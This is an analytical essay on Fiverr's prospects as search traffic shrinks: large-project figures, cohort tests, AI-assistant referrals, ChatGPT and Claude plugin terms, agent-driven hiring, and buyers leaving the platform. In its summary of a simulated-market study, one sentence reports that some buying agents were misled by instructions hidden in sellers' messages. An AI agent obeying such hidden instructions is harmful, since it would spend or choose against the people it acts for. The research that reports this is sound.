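Fiverr's plan depends on selling larger projects as small ones disappear. In 2025, the value of transactions over $1,000 grew 22.8%, and the number of buyers who spent more than $10,000 a year rose 7%, compared with 2% the year before. In the twelve months to June 2026, the number of clients who completed a project worth $1,000 or more was still up 13%, according to Quartr.

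In October, Fiverr reported that large projects had grown from 15% to 16% of the value of completed orders in a single quarter. Their share rose because total orders shrank, and Fiverr's figures suggest that the value of large projects fell slightly. In June, Fiverr had 2.7 million buyers who had spent an average of $368 each, or about $990 million in total, over twelve months. Large projects were 15% of that, or $149 million. By September, the total had fallen to about $910 million, and 16% of that is $146 million.

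Fiverr rounds its percentages, so the true change in the twelve-month total for large projects could be anything from a clear fall to a moderate rise. Even a flat total would be bad news. Each new quarter replaces the same quarter of the previous year, so a flat total would mean that large projects brought in about as much money in the summer of 2026 as in the summer of 2025, after growing by more than a fifth in 2025.

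Management reported growth of around 15% in the two strongest fields. That figure may reflect the better quarters before the summer, or other fields may have lost what these two gained. The earlier estimate that Fiverr might stop shrinking in a little over five years assumed 15% growth across all large projects, which now looks too optimistic.

Some of the growth in large projects may also come from combining orders. A buyer might once have placed three small orders, for a logo, a label and a box design, at $400 each. If Fiverr's matching service combines them into one $1,200 project, spending on large projects rises and spending on small ones falls, but the buyer's total spending stays the same. Fiverr could show how much this matters by reporting how much buyers of large projects spent in total before and after their first one.

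Lost search traffic could explain the slowdown, as management says. AI taking over large projects seems a less likely explanation, based on early evidence from the Remote Labor Index, where Manus completed projects worth less than half the average. But AI could still do part of a large project. If a company builds a first version of its app with an AI agent and hires a freelancer only to fix it, a $3,000 project may become an $800 one and no longer count as large.

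### A test with returning buyers

Fiverr could distinguish the effect of lost search traffic from that of AI replacing freelancers by looking at repeat customers. Someone who has bought three logos on Fiverr has an account and a designer they liked, and does not need Google to find the site again. If they stop ordering, lost search traffic is unlikely to be the reason.

Comparing cohorts, groups of customers who made their first purchase in the same period, can show whether Fiverr is only attracting fewer new customers or whether those customers also need it less. Suppose 100,000 people first bought on Fiverr in 2022 and placed 90,000 further orders over the following year, or 0.9 per person. Suppose also that AI answers in Google cut the number of first-time buyers to 60,000 in 2024. If they place 54,000 further orders over the following year, still 0.9 per person, Fiverr is attracting fewer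 customers, but they behave as before. If they place only 30,000, or 0.5 per person, something has also reduced their need for Fiverr.

A weak economy also makes returning customers order less, so to isolate the effect of AI, Fiverr would have to compare kinds of work, as the difference-in-differences studies do. If returning buyers of translations halved their orders while returning buyers of video editing ordered as much as before, AI would be the obvious explanation. If both groups cut back equally, the economy would be a more likely cause. Some buyers may also have started paying their freelancers directly to avoid Fiverr's fees, which looks the same in Fiverr's data as switching to AI. A short survey of customers who stopped ordering could help distinguish these causes.

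The test would be fairer if Fiverr looked separately at customers who use the app or go directly to the site, because some regular customers still reach it by typing its name into Google. Fiverr should also compare buyers whose first orders were similar. Someone who starts with a $2,000 website behaves differently from someone who starts with a $20 translation, and Fiverr has been trying to attract more buyers of the first kind.

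Fiverr's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* contains the only recent cohort information the company has published. Recent cohorts had fewer buyers, but those buyers spent more on average in their first year. Smaller cohorts fit the funnel explanation, but they could also result from people using AI and never trying Fiverr. The higher spending doesn't show that buyers returned more often, because first-year spending includes the first purchase. A buyer who places one $600 order and never returns adds more to the average than one who places five $100 orders.

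Fiverr evidently tracks repeat purchases, because in the same letter it lists "stronger retention and repeat behavior among high-value cohorts" as a sign investors can use to judge its plan. Figures for those customers alone would leave out buyers of small, simple jobs, who are the most likely to have replaced their freelancer with AI.

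## Whether AI assistants can supply Fiverr's customers, and on whose terms

Fiverr can't rely only on returning buyers, and it expects AI assistants to bring the new buyers it used to get from search. Its main evidence is that sales to first-time buyers who came through AI channels were about 64% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Edgeman. Edgeman's account of the call doesn't give the sales amount for either quarter. Without those amounts, nobody outside the company can tell whether these sales are significant yet.

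### How far 64% growth would go

If AI channels supplied 1% of sales to first-time buyers in the third quarter and kept growing at 64% a quarter, then after five more quarters they would supply

1% × 1.64⁵ ≈ 12%

of the original total. That would be the last quarter of 2027, around the time Levy-Dadon expects Fiverr's plan to start having a meaningful effect on its finances. With a different starting share, the same growth rate gives a very different answer.

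| Share of first-time sales at the start | Share of the original total after five quarters | Quarters needed to reach half the original total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.4% | about 11 |
| 1% | 12% | about 8 |
| 5% | 59% | about 5 |

Fiverr's other figures allow a rough conversion into dollars. Marketplace revenue of $55.4 million at a take rate of 28.2% implies about $196 million of orders in the quarter, about $70 million less than a year earlier. More than 60% of Fiverr's revenue comes from repeat business, so first-time buyers probably placed at most $79 million of those orders. One percent of that is $0.8 million. After five quarters of 64% growth, it would be a little over $9 million a quarter, about an eighth of the decline in quarterly orders. Repeat orders from some of the new buyers would add to this.

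Growth this fast rarely lasts, and part of it may come from opening new channels, a one-time gain. If the growth rate were 64% in the next quarter and then fell by a fourth every quarter (to 48%, 36% and so on), a channel that started at 1% would reach about 5% by the end of 2027 instead of 12%.

Upwork similarly reported that the value of work started through its MCP server grew by more than 150% from September to October 2026, but it didn't give the amount. The server had opened only in August. Upwork's clients spend about $300 million a month, so even $1 million of such work would have been a third of one percent of that spending.

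It is also hard to tell which sales an AI assistant caused. A shop owner may hear of Fiverr from ChatGPT, then type "fiverr" into Google the next day and place an order. Fiverr would probably count that as a sale from search, which would make the AI figure too low. Another owner may place an order through a link in ChatGPT but would have found Fiverr through Google a year earlier. That sale belongs in the AI figure, but it only replaces one that search used to bring.

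### Whether the visits are better

Kaufman says visitors from language models are fewer but have a clearer idea of what they want. Nobody has published a test of this for freelance marketplaces, but researchers have tested it for online shops.

*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2025) compared visitors from ChatGPT with visitors from other channels at 973 shopping sites between August 2024 and July 2025. ChatGPT supplied about 0.2% of all visits. Visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links, where another website earns a commission for the referral, were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media advertising were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's visitors became more likely to buy over the year.

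A later figure is more favourable to Kaufman. Adobe, whose software measures visits to many American shopping sites, reported in January 2026 that visitors from AI services were 31% more likely to buy than other visitors during the 2025 holiday season. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kaiser and Schulze's result, because their data ended several months before that season and the assistants had improved by then. Adobe also compared AI visitors with all other visitors, including people who had clicked on a social media advertisement without meaning to buy anything. That comparison favours AI visitors more than a comparison with search visitors alone would.

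Even at the better conversion rate, AI assistants would have to send Fiverr most of the visits it lost from search. If search and AI visitors place orders of the same size, and AI visitors are 31% more likely to order, Fiverr needs about 760 AI visitors to replace 1,000 search visits. At Kaiser and Schulze's rate, it needs 1,130. It would need fewer if AI visitors placed much larger orders, but Fiverr has not published order sizes by channel.

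### How hiring a freelancer differs from buying a product

Results from shops may be a poor guide to Fiverr. Someone who wants a particular lamp can choose by price and delivery time, because the lamp is the same from every shop. But a product video does not exist until a freelancer makes it, so the buyer has to judge the freelancer by past work, explain what the video is for, and often exchange several messages before ordering.

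An assistant can help customers a good deal in explaining what they need. The Letter Two's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026) points out that clients used to arrive at Upwork already knowing what kind of professional they wanted, whereas in ChatGPT they can start hiring in the same conversation in which they discover the need. For example, someone planning the launch of a new candle may realise only halfway through that it needs a video. Taskrabbit, a marketplace for household jobs, similarly uses Claude to collect the number of rooms and other details, give a local price and provide a booking link, according to Anthropic's *Taskrabbit Booking Assistance*. Visitors who come through AI assistants may therefore be more valuable to a services marketplace than to a shop.

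Freelancers' limited capacity also puts Fiverr at a disadvantage. A shop can sell the same lamp to a thousand people, but a video maker can perhaps take on five projects a month. An assistant that keeps recommending the same few freelancers will soon be sending buyers to people who are fully booked. To prevent this, Fiverr's server would have to report who is available, and the assistant would have to use that information.

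The other difference is that ChatGPT can make some of what Fiverr sells, such as a logo, but cannot make a physical product such as a lamp. When the candle seller asks an assistant for help with a video, the assistant may offer to make it. In late 2026, Anthropic's directory of services for Claude labeled Fiverr "Trending", along with Picsart Media Studio, which turns a user's clips into finished videos, and Stewdio, which makes motion graphics and brand assets from a description. The directory also lists Canva and Adobe. An assistant may therefore identify exactly what the customer needs and still send the customer to software instead of a person.

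### What ChatGPT and Claude allow

Outside services are available in OpenAI's ChatGPT as plugins (formerly called apps) and in Anthropic's Claude as connectors. Both companies accept competing services, and Upwork is available in both products. As of late 2026, the companies' main terms were as follows.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| How a service comes up | Users can call it by name; OpenAI may also suggest popular services | Claude suggests services the user has already connected |
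| When several could help | Services may not steer the model's choice | Claude shows them all and the user picks |
| Advertising | Services may not show advertisements | No paid placement |
| Payment | Normally on the service's own website | The user confirms each purchase |

Search brought Fiverr people who had never heard of it. Google would show a Fiverr page to anyone who typed "logo designer", without requiring them to sign up first. Claude suggests services that the user has connected, according to Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps*, and a person who connects Fiverr already knows what it is. In ChatGPT, Upwork tells its clients to type "@Upwork" before a request, so they need to know the name. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps* contrasted the two assistants in April 2026, when ChatGPT relied on users to select services by hand and Claude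 suggested them.

The integrations may therefore do more to keep existing customers than to attract new ones. New customers are more likely to find Fiverr through a link in an assistant's ordinary answer or by browsing the directory. Claude's directory lists 1,125 connectors, so the "Trending" label is valuable to Fiverr while it lasts. OpenAI also told developers, in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, that it might feature popular services more prominently or have ChatGPT recommend them. Under its *Plugin guidelines*, OpenAI now offers such "enhanced distribution" to services that it judges to be useful and satisfying to users.

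A customer who has connected both Fiverr and Upwork should see both in Claude. Anthropic orders the options by how useful they are likely to be to the user and takes no payment for recommendations, a promise it repeats in *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*. This protects Fiverr from being outbid for first place by a richer rival, but it also means Fiverr cannot make up for a lower ranking by buying an advertisement, as it can in search.

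OpenAI's payment rules are awkward for a marketplace like Fiverr. Its guidelines say that "plugins may conduct commerce only for physical goods" and bar them from directly or indirectly selling digital products or services, such as subscriptions, digital content, tokens and credits. OpenAI does not say whether a logo drawn by a freelancer counts as a digital service. It evidently allows plugins to search for freelancers, since both marketplaces are in ChatGPT, and it may not have had human labour in mind when it wrote the rule. In December 2025 it said it was exploring other ways for services to earn money, including through digital goods.

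Upwork avoids the problem by sending clients to its own site for the last steps. Upwork says a client can prepare an offer in ChatGPT but must send it and pay on upwork.com. Clients who use its Claude integration also pay on the website. Upwork's process has many steps, so moving the last of them to another page does it little harm. Fiverr relies more on one-step purchases, which ChatGPT cannot offer if the rule covers freelance work. OpenAI has an in-chat payment system, Instant Checkout, but it is still in beta and open only to selected marketplaces.

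This arrangement also protects Fiverr. As long as buyers pay on its site, Fiverr collects its commission, knows who the customer is and can ask them to return directly. Kaufman's statement that the integrations leave Fiverr's economic model unchanged is believable under the current terms. OpenAI's guidelines include no commission on sales that begin in a plugin, and Upwork charges neither clients nor freelancers extra for using it through Claude.

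His statement is less reassuring about the future, because a rule that looks harmless now bars services from charging ChatGPT users a special fee or surcharge. If OpenAI later asked for a share of each order, Fiverr could not pass the cost on to ChatGPT users alone. It would have to accept the lower income, raise prices for everyone or leave ChatGPT.

Fiverr's advertising income is already at risk, because a promoted listing inside ChatGPT would probably break OpenAI's ban on advertisements in plugins. Upwork has told its freelancers that paying to boost a profile has no effect on the results in either assistant. If Fiverr does the same, its services revenue may fall even if its commission on each order stays the same.

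OpenAI also bars plugins from asking for more information than the task requires, and from requesting the whole conversation or trying to reconstruct it. The rule is sensible for privacy, but it stops Fiverr from recovering the project details that customers give an assistant instead of Mira.

Marketplaces can limit what they offer through AI assistants to draw clients to their own websites. Upwork shows at most ten freelancers at a time in Claude, with a short preview of each, and clients have to visit its website to see full profiles or more freelancers. But OpenAI restricts this tactic by forbidding services to offer a worse version of a feature in ChatGPT than on their own sites. Fiverr could presumably keep Mira out of ChatGPT, but it could not offer a deliberately weaker version there.

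### When an agent picks the freelancer

For now, the person in the conversation makes the final choice. Fiverr's APIs and command-line tools are meant for software that may one day make that choice on its own, and researchers have tested how well AI agents do this.

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which some agents acted for customers and others for businesses such as restaurants and home contractors (*Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In experiments with 100 customers and 300 businesses, a customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers had invented the customers' wishes and the businesses' prices, so they could calculate how close each purchase came to the best one available.

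The best models came close to the optimum when search results were ideal, but did much worse as the market grew and the results became messier. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better offer. Some were misled by false credentials or by instructions hidden in a business's messages, while others resisted most such manipulation.

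If agents hired video makers in this way, the candle seller's agent might write to five of them and accept an automatic reply that arrives in ten seconds. The best candidate, asleep in Manila, would answer six hours later and find the job gone. Freelancers would have to be online at all hours or have their own agents answer for them. Agencies with staff in several time zones would have an advantage over individuals. Upwork Now already gives an advantage to freelancers who are online at the right moment, though clients with urgent jobs want that.

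Fiverr's fixed listings reduce this problem because the server returns them all together, with prices, so no freelancer replies first. The problem remains for custom projects that need a quote, which Fiverr wants more of. A marketplace could solve much of it by collecting quotes for a few hours and sending them to the agent in one batch. The delay would matter little for a website that takes a month to build.

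*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI agents choose from a page of products. The researchers built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and any labels. Because the changes were random, a product that sold better in one position than another did so because of the position, not its quality.

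Like people, the agents generally preferred lower prices, better ratings and more reviews, but how much each of these mattered varied widely between models. All of the models favoured products in the top row of the page, but the column they favoured varied. The agents were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one endorsed by the shop. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to the agents, could raise its sales considerably.

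The dislike of sponsored products also hurts Fiverr's advertising business. Freelancers who pay to appear first may lose as many orders from the "sponsored" label as they gain from the position, in which case they will stop paying. Endorsements from Fiverr itself would give it some influence over agents that read its pages. A badge for good work could direct many orders, provided the agents have reason to trust it and Fiverr doesn't sell it as another form of advertising.

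A preference for high ratings favours freelancers who already have them. Upwork's integrations already filter by Job Success Score, so a newcomer without a record will probably not appear, however good their work. A buyer browsing a website may scroll down to someone new and cheap, but when an assistant shows ten names, or an agent picks one, new freelancers have fewer chances to earn a first review. Fiverr would need to reserve some places for them, or it would slowly run out of people to replace those who leave. This matters especially to Fiverr because it prides itself on recruiting freelancers for new services within weeks, and those freelancers start without reviews.

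The differences between models add a risk that freelancers know from search engines. If an assistant's operator switches models, a translator whose listing suited the old one could lose half her orders without changing anything. She could rewrite her listing to suit the new model, but other freelancers could do the same, which would make listings a worse guide to the work.

Both experiments used 2025 models in simulated markets, and newer models may wait for more offers or compare them more carefully. The agents also chose without human input, unlike Claude when it uses its connectors. The same biases could still matter when a person makes the choice, because the assistant decides which few freelancers that person sees.

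### What a marketplace still provides

An assistant that finds a good video maker has done only part of Fiverr's job. The candle seller still has to pay a stranger, possibly in another country, for a video that has not been made yet. Fiverr holds the money, keeps the messages and files that show what the two agreed, and settles disputes between them. According to Fiverr's *FAQs for clients*, if an order falls through, the price and the service fee return to the buyer's Fiverr balance for use on another order. The balance protects buyers and gives them a reason to try again on Fiverr rather than elsewhere.

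The operator of an AI assistant could copy some of what Fiverr provides more easily than the rest. Payment companies already sell the technology for holding money, and other firms check identities. Settling disputes takes staff, rules and a willingness to upset one side. Work history would take longest to copy, since a freelancer builds it up over years of completed orders, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has such orders. An operator can display Fiverr's ratings while Fiverr cooperates, but it would have to start collecting its own if Fiverr withdrew. Even the operator of a powerful assistant therefore has reason to keep working with some marketplace, though not necessarily Fiverr.

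Buyers and freelancers can also leave the marketplace without an assistant's help. Once they know each other, they can arrange the next job by email and avoid the marketplace's fee. *Trust and Disintermediation* (Gu and Zhu, 2021) describes a randomised experiment that gave some clients of an online freelance marketplace better information about freelancers' quality. These clients were more likely to hire good freelancers, which should have raised the marketplace's income. But when they trusted a freelancer enough, they were also more likely to take the work off the marketplace, which offset the gain.

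The result points to a risk in Fiverr's plan to make better matches. A buyer who finds an excellent designer on the first try needs Fiverr's protection less when hiring that designer again. The effect should be strongest among repeat customers, who bring in most of Fiverr's revenue.

A simple calculation shows which orders are most at risk. Let *V* be the value of an order and *p* the chance that something goes wrong which Fiverr would have put right, at the cost of the whole payment. By dealing directly, the two sides save Fiverr's 28.2% but take on the risk themselves, along with some trouble over contracts, invoices and payment that costs them *h*. Leaving pays when

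(0.282 − *p*) × *V* > *h*.

With a stranger, *p* might be 30%, and leaving isn't worthwhile for an order of any size. After one or two good jobs, *p* might be 5%. If avoiding the trouble of leaving is worth $50 to them, they then gain by leaving on any order above about $216. A $20 translation isn't worth the trouble, because they would save less than $6 in fees. On a $2,000 website, they would save $564 in fees and be about $414 better off after allowing for the risk and the trouble.

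In practice, many people stay on Fiverr for other reasons. A freelancer who moves a job off the platform earns no review for it and may lose their account if Fiverr finds out. Companies often prefer one supplier that sends proper invoices. Large orders may also carry a lower fee than the average used here.

AI assistants make leaving Fiverr easier because they reduce *h*, the trouble of doing so. An assistant can draft the contract, prepare the invoice, track deadlines and compare the delivered files with the brief. If that cuts *h* from $50 to $10, leaving is worthwhile on orders above about $43. This can happen without the assistant replacing Fiverr as the intermediary, and the assistant's operator may earn nothing from it. Buyers and freelancers therefore have the most to gain from leaving in the large projects and lasting relationships that Fiverr is moving towards.
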